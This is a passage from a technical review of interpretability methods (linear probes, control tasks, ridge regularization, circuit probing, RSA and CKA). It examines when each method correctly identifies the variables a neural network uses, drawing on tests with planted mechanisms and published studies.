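If all four inputs are equally common, a logistic-regression probe for XOR on the first layer gives a probability of ½ for every input. The two inputs with differing bits, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the same average activations as the two with matching bits, (0, 0) and (1, 1). XOR is therefore uncorrelated with either unit, and the best weights are zero. On the second layer, a probe recovers XOR perfectly by adding the two units' activations. Copying both activations from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, as expected from the mechanism.

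The analyst would be right to report that the first layer does not represent XOR linearly, but wrong to conclude that the network does not use XOR. A nonlinear probe on the first layer would find XOR, but it would also find "A and B", "A or B" and every other function of two bits, whether or not the network computes them. Giving the probe more capacity makes it miss fewer variables but produce more false positives.

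### What a high score needs for comparison

The baseline accuracy of a linear probe on an untrained network can be very high. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report several features of 32 binary inputs. The easiest feature was the value of one input, and a linear probe on the last hidden layer of an untrained network decoded it with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The trained network does use this feature, but high probe accuracy after training is not evidence that it does, because accuracy was that high before training.

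A probe may also score well because it has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on the language model ELMo. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

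| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the random tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. Both shrinking the hidden layer and penalising large weights did.

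*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task looks nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe is a pure memoriser. The paper instead proposes comparing how much information the activations carry before and after a control function alters them. Belinkov notes that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a code can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure penalises a probe's complexity as well as its errors.

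Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

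Selectivity, like the controls discussed earlier, does not distinguish used variables from unused ones. In the three-variable network, selectivity is the same for U as for E and H.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, came closer to planting an unused variable. They trained some networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences. For one architecture, its accuracy was 82.8 per cent on the past-tense network and 82.9 per cent on the ordinary one.

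Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a simpler test, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings contained an irrelevant "c" at a random later position. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c".

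These experiments show that a network can encode information that its task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, though, so they did not confirm that the networks left this information unused. They suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. That is reasonable for a flexible probe, but the XOR example shows that a negative result from a linear probe can be misleading.

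Scores also depend on the number of possible answers. In *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles of Biological Neural Networks*, Bae, Kim and Kim (2021) trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, and it recognised only 28 per cent of the cats. A linear classifier on its last hidden layer, trained to separate cats from everything else, recognised 82 per cent. Chance is 10 per cent for the network, which had ten options, and 50 per cent for the classifier, which had two. Quoting only the 82 per cent would overstate how well the network recognises cats.

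Comparing two variables is just as difficult. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded speakers' identities from a speech model with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent. They point out that these accuracies do not show which variable shapes the activations more. Their alternative, the encoding probe, predicts the activations from all the variables together and measures how much worse the prediction gets without each one. This helps with correlated variables, but they acknowledge that it cannot show what a model uses. In the three-variable network, it would attribute four times as much of the variance to U as to H.

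### Why least squares favours quiet directions

The obvious next step is to intervene along the direction that a probe has found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the result can depend heavily on how the analyst fitted the probe. They compare ordinary least squares with ridge regression, a form of regularization that adds a penalty for large weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

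To see the difference, subtract the averages from the activations and from the target variable f, and describe the activations by their principal components. These are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let zⱼ be the position of input j along one of these directions and w the probe's weight on it. Because the components are uncorrelated, the terms that would link their weights add up to zero, and the best weight for each direction is the one that minimises

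Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Σⱼ zⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0,

and therefore

w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ).

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of inputs, n, turns the two sums into a covariance and a variance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

With λ = 0, which is ordinary least squares, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a slight chance covariance with the target. If the direction has standard deviation σᵥ and no real relation to a target with standard deviation σ_f, the sample covariance will typically be about σᵥσ_f/√n. Dividing by the variance, σᵥ², gives a weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ approaches zero. Ridge regression prevents this because the denominator can never be smaller than λ/n.

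The following made-up example has one loud direction, which the network uses, and one quiet direction, which it doesn't. The last two rows give the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's prediction by 1.

| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Weight with λ/n = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
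| Change needed with λ = 0 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| Change needed with λ/n = 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

If the target has a variance of 1, the quiet direction adds only one percentage point to the variance that the least-squares probe explains, but the probe gives it nearly all the weight. Editing the activations along this probe's direction therefore leaves the loud direction almost unchanged, and the output barely changes. An analyst could easily conclude that the network doesn't use the variable. The ridge probe predicts slightly less well, but editing along its direction changes the loud direction, which the output depends on.

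### Regularized and unregularized probes in two models

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3, the process with three hidden states described earlier. Emneby's team fitted probes to the exact belief state for every sequence of one to eight letters, then edited the activations to move the belief towards a chosen value. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's new predictions and the correct predictions for the chosen belief.

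The second was the language model Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Here the probe predicted the person's year of birth. To test a probe's direction, Emneby and colleagues took the activation along it from one person's prompt and put it into another's. The intervention loss compares the decade the model then predicted with the first person's decade of birth.

For both models they also used DAS to find the directions that worked best under intervention. An angle of 0° in the table means a probe found the same directions as DAS, and 90° means it found unrelated ones. The table shows the ridge probes with the lowest intervention loss among the values of λ they tried.

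| Model | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

On Mess3, the least-squares probe's decoding error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was about 100 times larger. On Llama, intervening along the least-squares direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The ridge probe roughly halved that loss.

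Only Mess3 has an exact answer key. For Llama, each person's year of birth is known, but the model may have learned the wrong year, and nobody knows how the model should respond to each intervention. The Mess3 key gives the belief states and the correct predictions, but not the direction along which the transformer represents the belief state. DAS is a useful reference for that direction because it optimises the effect of interventions, but the direction it finds was not planted.

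Testing the probes on held-out data exposed the problem on Llama but not on the Mess3 model. On Llama, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's loss hardly changed. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the least-squares probe still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though interventions along its direction still had almost no effect. A low-variance direction can covary reliably with a variable even if the network does not use that direction.

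Emneby and colleagues also considered whether the least-squares probe had spread a useful direction over many weak components. They used DAS to search within the 100 components that Llama's least-squares probe weighted most heavily, and found no direction that affected the output. Ridge regression does not simply pick the highest-variance direction either, since in Llama it largely ignored a component with about 6,700 times the variance of the direction it chose.

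The Mess3 result may be somewhat extreme. A single direction held 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and the variance along it was about 10⁻¹⁸. Variation that small could be rounding error, and some regression software would discard such a direction automatically. The derivation also covers only regression on numerical variables, while most probes use logistic regression. It shows that least squares can go wrong, but not that ridge regression will find the directions a network uses.

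The finding still matters for any test on planted networks. The transformer's output depends on Mess3's belief state, but an experimenter using a plain least-squares probe followed by an intervention would have concluded that the belief state was unused. It would also be wrong to blame linear probing in general, because a ridge probe on the same activations gets a much better result.

### Circuit probing on tasks with known variables

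Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, search for a variable in the network's weights. They freeze an attention or feed-forward layer and learn which of its neurons to keep, so that the layer gives similar outputs for inputs that share a value of the variable and different outputs for inputs that don't. They then take one example output for each value and classify each new input by the example closest to its output. Finally, they remove the neurons they found from the full network and check whether its behaviour changes.

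They compared this method with linear and nonlinear probes on small transformers trained to do arithmetic with remainders. The transformers learned their mechanisms through ordinary training, but the tasks are simple enough that one can list the variables a network might use. A version of DAS could check which ones it used.

In one task, a network could compute a² − b² either by squaring both numbers and subtracting or by multiplying a + b by a − b. All three kinds of probe detected the squares but not a + b or a − b, and interventions with DAS supported the same conclusion. An analyst with only a linear probe would have chosen the right mechanism.

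On another task, a² + b, the linear probe gave a false positive. It decoded b² with 100 per cent accuracy, as did the nonlinear probe, although the task doesn't require b². Circuit probing reached 54.9 per cent, where chance is 50. The network does need b, and each value of b has its own symbol, so a probe can learn which square belongs to each symbol even if the network never computes the square. Circuit probing can't do this, because it succeeds only if the network's own neurons give similar outputs for two values of b with the same square.

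The same problem affected the variable the network did use. The ordinary probes decoded a² almost from the start of training, long before the network could solve new examples. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and exceeded 90 per cent before the 10,000th pass through the training data. The network's accuracy on new examples was nearly perfect by pass 17,500.

In a third experiment, one network learned two tasks. Both needed the remainder of a, but the first also needed a remainder of b and the second a remainder of c. For each task, the linear probe detected only the variables that the task needed, while the nonlinear probe also detected the irrelevant one. The linear probe did better here than on a² + b, likely because the network did not need to carry the irrelevant number to the position where Lepori and colleagues applied the probe.

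Removing the circuit for b's remainder reduced accuracy to 3.2 per cent on the first task and 28.1 per cent on the second, so the damage was partly specific to the first task. Amnesic probing, which erases all the linearly decodable information about a variable and observes the effect on the output, reduced both accuracies to below 3 per cent. Erasing everything that predicts a variable can also destroy other information that the network needs.

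Circuit probing has a similar weakness. Removing the neurons it selected for b² ruined the network's performance on a² + b, although the network doesn't use b². An analyst who looked only at the effect of removal would have wrongly concluded that the network uses b², as with the linear probe. The decoding score prevented that mistake here, but a few arithmetic networks are not enough to estimate how often circuit probing is wrong.

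### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

Ordinary language models have no known mechanism to check a probe against, but researchers can test whether the features that raise a probe's score also affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly each affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

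Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed it for 1 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the first two results were closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 per cent.

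Part of that gap follows from the design, because the shared features had to rank highly for their influence on the output. Comparing two ways of using the probe is more informative. Choosing 16 features by alignment alone changed 6.1 per cent of answers, while choosing them by both alignment and activity changed 17.6 per cent. This fits the analysis of quiet directions, where a direction with a large weight can contribute little to the probe's predictions.

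Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token, and found a sharper separation between them. Removing the features that mattered only for the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only for the next token changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25 per cent of cases.

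The toxicity features look like U in the three-variable network, but the experiment measured only one token, and a model could detect toxic language at that token and use the information several words later. In a planted network, the experimenter would know whether any later step reads the variable.

### The missing test on a suite of planted networks

No published study appears to have scored linear probes across a suite of compiled or SIIT-trained networks. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed testing probes on Tracr's compiled networks, whose representations people fully understand. The studies above cover only a few networks each, so nobody can yet give a sensitivity or a false-positive rate for linear probes on planted mechanisms.

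Researchers have mainly used InterpBench, the collection of networks trained with SIIT, to test methods that search for circuits. Gupta and colleagues compared five of these methods, including Subnetwork Probing, which is not a linear probe despite its name. The researchers left out methods for finding features because each network performs only one task and has too few features to pack several into the same dimensions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also uses InterpBench to score circuits, and counts wrong and missing connections separately. *MIB* lists two benchmarks that compare ways of locating features, RAVEL and CausalGym, but both use language models without a planted mechanism.

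### Choices for the analyst

The right capacity for a probe depends on the claim being tested. A linear probe suits the claim that a layer holds a variable in linear form. If it fails, trying later layers is safer than adding hidden units, as the XOR network shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* favours the most complex probe available because its aim is to estimate all the information in the activations. Such a probe is unsuitable for finding a mechanism, because it can compute a variable that the network has not computed. An analyst who needs a nonlinear probe can use a control task to find the smallest one that keeps its accuracy.

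For regression probes, Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of λ values and keeping the one with the best intervention results. Choosing λ by decoding accuracy, even on held-out data, can select the wrong probe, as it would have on Mess3. The analyst should tune λ on one set of interventions and report the result on another, or the final score will be too optimistic. Neuroscientists who can record activity but not change it cannot tune λ this way.

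The layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the one where the network computes the variable. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess its part of speech. Running the same probe on the network's input is a useful baseline. If the probe succeeds there, its success in later layers is only weak evidence of what the network has computed.

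The analyst should also test the probe on combinations of variables that were absent from its training data. Suppose U always equals E in the training inputs for the three-variable network. A lightly regularized probe for U then settles on weights of about (3/13, 0, 2/13), because the first activation is the larger of the two signals. The probe is perfect on new inputs where U equals E, but when they differ it predicts about −5U/13, which always has the wrong sign. If U equals E throughout the dataset, a random split can't reveal this error. Ravichander and colleagues took a similar precaution with language by keeping the words that signalled tense in the probe's training data out of its test data.

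Intervening along the probe's direction doesn't correct this kind of error. For example, the base input from the first table has E = H = U = 1, and a source input could have E = U = −1 and H = 1. Swapping along the faulty probe's direction changes the activations from (3, 1, 2) to (−3, 1, −2) and the output from 4 to −2. The output changes only because the swap also changes E, but the network appears to use U. The analyst therefore has to test the probe on new combinations of the variables before intervening, and then choose base and source inputs that differ only in the variable of interest.

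If the output changes, it should change to the value the mechanism predicts, and swaps along random directions should have much less effect. If the output does not change, the variable may still be in use, as the belief state was in the Mess3 transformer. The probe may have found the wrong direction, so before calling the variable unused, the analyst should repeat the test with a regularized probe and also swap the whole component.

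## Testing representational similarity analysis against the planted answer

A least-squares probe can rescale the activations, so it can find a variable that contributes very little to them. RSA can't rescale them, so the distances between patterns depend mostly on the variables that change the activations most, whether or not the network uses those variables. In simple cases, a short formula gives the exact RSA score, so we can work out in advance which planted mechanisms RSA would fail to distinguish.

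### How variance sets the score

Suppose a layer encodes several independent variables along orthogonal directions, and each variable is +1 or −1 equally often. If the layer encodes variable k with size aₖ, the variance along that direction is aₖ². The variable's share of the total variance is vₖ = aₖ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², where the sum is over all the variables.

Switching variable k from −1 to +1 moves the activations by 2aₖ. The squared distance between the patterns for two inputs is therefore

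d² = 4 Σ aₖ²δₖ,

where δₖ is 1 if the two inputs differ in variable k and 0 if they don't. If we draw the two inputs independently, each δₖ equals 1 half of the time. It then has a variance of ¼ and is uncorrelated with the others.

Now take a second network that holds the variables with shares wₖ. Dividing each network's distances by its total variance doesn't affect a correlation, so we can compare 4Σvₖδₖ with 4Σwₖδₖ. Only terms for the same variable contribute to the covariance, which is 16 · ¼ · Σvw = 4Σvw. In the same way, the two variances are 4Σv² and 4Σw². The correlation between the two RDMs is therefore

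r = Σvw / √(Σv² Σw²).

A variable that only one of the networks holds has a share of zero in the other.

Linear CKA gives the same result. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, writes the CKA formula in terms of covariance matrices. If the second network holds variable k with size bₖ, the covariance matrix between the networks has one entry, aₖbₖ, for each variable, and the squares of these entries sum to Σaₖ²bₖ². The networks' own covariance matrices have entries aₖ² and bₖ², which gives the formula above.

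For the small network's four inputs, where the layer held S and D equally and the hypothesis held only S, the formula gives 0.71. The CKA score was also 0.71, but the RDM correlation was 0.5 because an RDM leaves out comparisons of an input with itself. With four inputs, these make up a quarter of all independently drawn pairs. The gap closes as the number of inputs grows.

The table shows the formula's results for three cases. Each network's two outputs give the values of two variables, so the network uses both variables. The variable E is easy to compute, and H₁ and H₂ are hard.

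| Case | First set of shares | Second set of shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks with the same easy variable but different hard ones | E 0.9, H₁ 0.1 | E 0.9, H₂ 0.1 | 0.81/0.82 = 0.99 |
| Two networks with the same variables but reversed shares | E 0.9, H₁ 0.1 | E 0.1, H₁ 0.9 | 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 |
| One network and a hypothesis with a single variable | E 0.9, H₁ 0.1 | E 1 | 0.9/√0.82 = 0.99 |
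| | E 0.9, H₁ 0.1 | H₁ 1 | 0.1/√0.82 = 0.11 |

The networks that differ in one of their two variables look almost identical, and the networks with the same mechanism look very different, so an analyst who treated a high score as evidence of a shared mechanism would misjudge both pairs. The shares don't limit what a network can do, because the next layer can multiply a small signal by a large weight. In a compiled network, an experimenter could produce the whole range of scores from one mechanism by making some activations larger and the weights applied to them correspondingly smaller.

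RSA also has trouble separating used from unused variables. In the three-variable network with activations (3E, H, 2U) and output 3E + H, the single-variable hypotheses score 0.91 for E, 0.40 for U and 0.10 for H. U scores four times as high as H, even though the output depends on H and not on U.

### An easy feature and a hard one

The shares in these cases are made up, but training can produce similar ones. Lampinen and colleagues showed this in 2024, in the same experiments that measured how much a probe can decode from an untrained network. They trained a four-layer network to compute two outputs from 32 binary inputs. One output was the value of a single input, and the other was the parity of four different inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

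After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. Each output was a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the two features had the same role in that layer. To measure how strongly the layer represented each feature, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature's value and calculated how much of the variance this explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up article by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports over 50 per cent for the easy feature (the single input) and about 5 per cent for the hard one (the parity). If the rest of the variance is unrelated to both features, a hypothesis RDM for the easy feature would correlate with the network's RDM about ten times as strongly as one for the hard feature.

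The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the parity. By the end of training, the two largest directions of variation showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no clear sign of the parity. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the parity. Beating chance on the parity required at least four directions.

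They also confirmed that one of the trained networks used both features. For each feature, they calculated the average difference between activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing its answer for the other. Smaller changes were enough to reverse the parity answer, as expected for a feature with less variance.

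For the RSA comparison, they trained five networks on each of many pairs of features and correlated the networks' RDMs. The RDMs of two networks that both computed parities were less correlated with each other than either was with the RDM of a network that reported only single inputs. The pattern was similar with cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance than Euclidean distance. The 2025 article adds a comparison with networks trained on one feature. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

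The formula explains the second comparison, which is close to the single-variable case in the table. It doesn't fully explain why the parity networks looked so different, because two networks that held the same variables in the same shares would score 1. Lampinen and colleagues point to another possible cause. A network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To find the parity of W, X, Y and Z, one network might first compute the XOR of W and X and the XOR of Y and Z. Another might pair W with Y and X with Z. Suppose each network gives 0.4 of its variance to each intermediate variable and 0.2 to the parity. The networks then share only the parity, and their score is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11.

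These two networks compute different intermediate variables, so their mechanisms differ and a low score would be correct. Lampinen and colleagues fixed which features the networks output but not how the networks computed them, so some of the low scores between parity networks may reflect real differences in mechanism. The higher scores between a parity network and one that computes no parity are harder to defend.

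The order of learning also affected the gap in variance. Training on the parity first narrowed it, though the easy feature still dominated. The gap closed only when the measure also included the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four inputs, which covers all the ways of representing them.

### Biases that change direction

An analyst cannot reliably correct for this by assuming that easy features always take up too much of the variance, because Lampinen and colleagues found exceptions. They trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, of which colour was the easiest to learn. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first. When each image had three objects and each feature had only two categories,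 the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

Training settings had a similar effect in the networks with binary inputs. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, the fully trained networks gave slightly more variance to the hard feature. With plain gradient descent and the same dropout, the easy feature kept the larger share. If the easy and hard features had variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in one network and 0.45 and 0.55 in another, the networks' similarity score would be 0.71, even though both used the same two features.

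Features present in 10 per cent of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier, but part of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. A binary feature present in a tenth of the inputs has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half, so it contributes less variance to the activations even when both features change them by the same amount.

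### Used variables hidden by encryption

A network could in principle use a variable that leaves no recognisable trace in the distances. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns encrypted values into a new encrypted value, which decrypts to exactly what the same step would have produced on the original data.

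The intermediate variables are all present, and each affects the next as the mechanism requires. But the encryption is designed to hide any simple relation between a value and its encrypted form, so a linear probe would fail and a hypothesis RDM for the variable should score close to zero. An interchange intervention would still work, because copying an encrypted value from one run into another that uses the same key would change the decrypted output as the mechanism predicts.

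This is a thought experiment, and nobody has suggested that trained networks encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think the extra computation such schemes require may be one reason why networks and brains tend to use simpler formats. The example still shows that a system can use variables without representing them in a form that RSA or a linear probe can detect.

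### Different features with similar distances

The formula assumes that the variables are independent, but features of real images rarely are. If two balanced binary features agree on 90 per cent of the inputs, their correlation is 0.8. If one network encodes only the first feature and another encodes only the second, their RDMs correlate at 0.8², or 0.64, although the networks have no variable in common.

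Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) called this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* and produced it in trained networks. They trained one image network on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel whose location indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified new images perfectly with it and close to chance without it, so they relied on it, while the ordinary network ignored it.

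In one version, Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On test images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was then about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the locations were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or when the test images had no pixel. The researchers call this dependence on the test images a modulation effect.

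They got similar results with brain recordings. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques as well as a network trained normally on photographs did. The macaques had seen the images without the patches. The researchers again chose the patch locations to fit the recordings, so the experiment shows that a high score is possible without shared features, but not that it is likely by accident.

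Dujmović and colleagues addressed that objection in a final experiment. Without using any brain data, they placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things in one region, inanimate things in another, and faces and bodies grouped within the animate region. The resulting network matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while random locations gave a much lower score. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy could have this effect, and colour, texture and shape may all follow it to some degree.

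Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable, not just possible. That goes further than their evidence, because they acknowledge that they can't tell whether such features explain the scores in published studies. Estimating how often these mistakes occur would require a set of networks that weren't designed to cause them.

### Differently organised units with the same distances

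In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed the internal organisation of networks and checked whether the similarity scores changed. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra term in the loss encouraged hidden units to respond alike if they responded most strongly to the same digit, which produced clusters of units specialised for particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. The table compares 20 networks of each type. The similarity scores are relative to the ordinary networks. Procrustes measures how well one set of activations fits another after rotation and rescaling.

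| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant, but those in the last two are. A layer with two units shows why. If the units hold E and H, the distances between patterns are the same as when they hold (E + H)/√2 and (E − H)/√2, because the second layer is a rotation of the first. This is true even though the first layer has one specialist for each variable and the second has none.

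Whether the RSA result is wrong here depends on what it is used to claim. RSA can't show which units hold a variable, but a high score may still correctly indicate a shared mechanism, because networks that share one may hold its variables in different directions. Bertram and colleagues estimated each unit's influence from gradients and activations, and found that the clustered networks used more separate pathways for different digits. They didn't confirm this by changing the activations, and they don't claim that their measure of organisation identifies causal circuits. The results on blurred digits show that the networks respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

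Bertram and colleagues also found that, in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, RSA and CKA scores were close to their maximum with only 5 per cent of the neurons, even when they picked the neurons at random. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what the other 95 per cent are doing.

### When similarity does follow function

For one class of networks, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly when RSA tracks the function a network computes. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, in which the output is W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged:

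(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, and the distances between them usually change too. With enough hidden units, the network can also represent irrelevant parts of the input and cancel their effect at the output. Braun and colleagues found one solution that performed the task perfectly even though its hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. When they moved at random among such solutions, RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably, whether the networks being compared computed the same function or different ones.

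The training data alone determine the distances between patterns if the network must also minimise certain quantities, so RSA scores stay constant. One such constraint minimises the hidden activations and output weights together, and another minimises all the weights. The two constraints lead to different distances, so networks under different constraints won't match perfectly, even if they compute the same function.

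Braun and colleagues asked what might push a network towards such a solution. Accuracy on new inputs and robustness to noise in the inputs don't, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does, as the pair of networks with reversed shares shows. Suppose the hidden layer holds aE and bH, and the output weights 1/a and 1/b restore both variables to their original size. Noise in the output weights does more damage when the activations are large, as measured by a² + b². Noise in the input weights does more damage when the output weights are large, as measured by 1/a² + 1/b². If these two quantities count equally, their sum is 4 when a² = b² = 1 and about 7.6 when a² = 1.8 and b² = 0.2, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Two networks selected for this kind of robustness would therefore both move towards equal shares, and their score would rise from 0.22 to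 1.

Nonlinear networks allow a similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits, then changed its activations for 1,024 images until together they looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its answers on the training set. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the function affects the activations in only three ways. The formula shows what each can do to a layer that starts with equal shares of E and H:

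- **Scaling** makes a unit's activation larger and its output weights smaller. Tripling the activation for E gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the score against the original layer is 0.78.
- **Duplication** replaces a unit with copies that divide its output weights between them. Nine copies of the unit for E have the same effect as tripling it.
- **Addition** inserts units whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out. An unused variable with nine times the variance of E and H combined lowers the score to 0.08.

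Theiss and colleagues demonstrated this on XOR. Gradient descent found two families of two-unit solutions that agree on the four XOR inputs but differ on inputs in between, and the similarity matrices of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. After adding units, they could make networks from different families look alike and networks with exactly the same function look unrelated. They also showed that minimising a norm restores a unique arrangement under certain conditions, as in the linear case.

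So the way an experimenter builds a planted network partly determines how well RSA does. This applies to trained networks as well as compiled ones, because interchange intervention training rewards correct outputs after a swap, whatever the variance. A penalty on large weights may bring the scores closer to the function, but an experimenter should test this before relying on it. Lampinen and colleagues report that the bias towards easy features generally persisted with weight decay, which suggests that the penalty won't always be enough.

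### Whether RSA was meant to identify mechanisms

One reply is that nobody designed these measures to certify a circuit. Kriegeskorte and Kievit presented RSA as a description of how activity patterns are arranged, and by that standard every score in the worked cases is right. The two networks that share E do arrange their inputs almost identically, and H₁, which scores 0.11, does contribute little to the distances. Bertram and colleagues write that their results "delimit what those metrics can support" rather than invalidate them. Dujmović and colleagues likewise say they object to certain inferences, not to RSA itself.

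Researchers do draw those inferences. Dujmović and colleagues cite Cichy and colleagues, who found similar RDMs in an image network and the human visual cortex and concluded that the brain's visual representations emerge because of the demands of categorising objects. The arrangement of the patterns alone can't establish how the representations came about.

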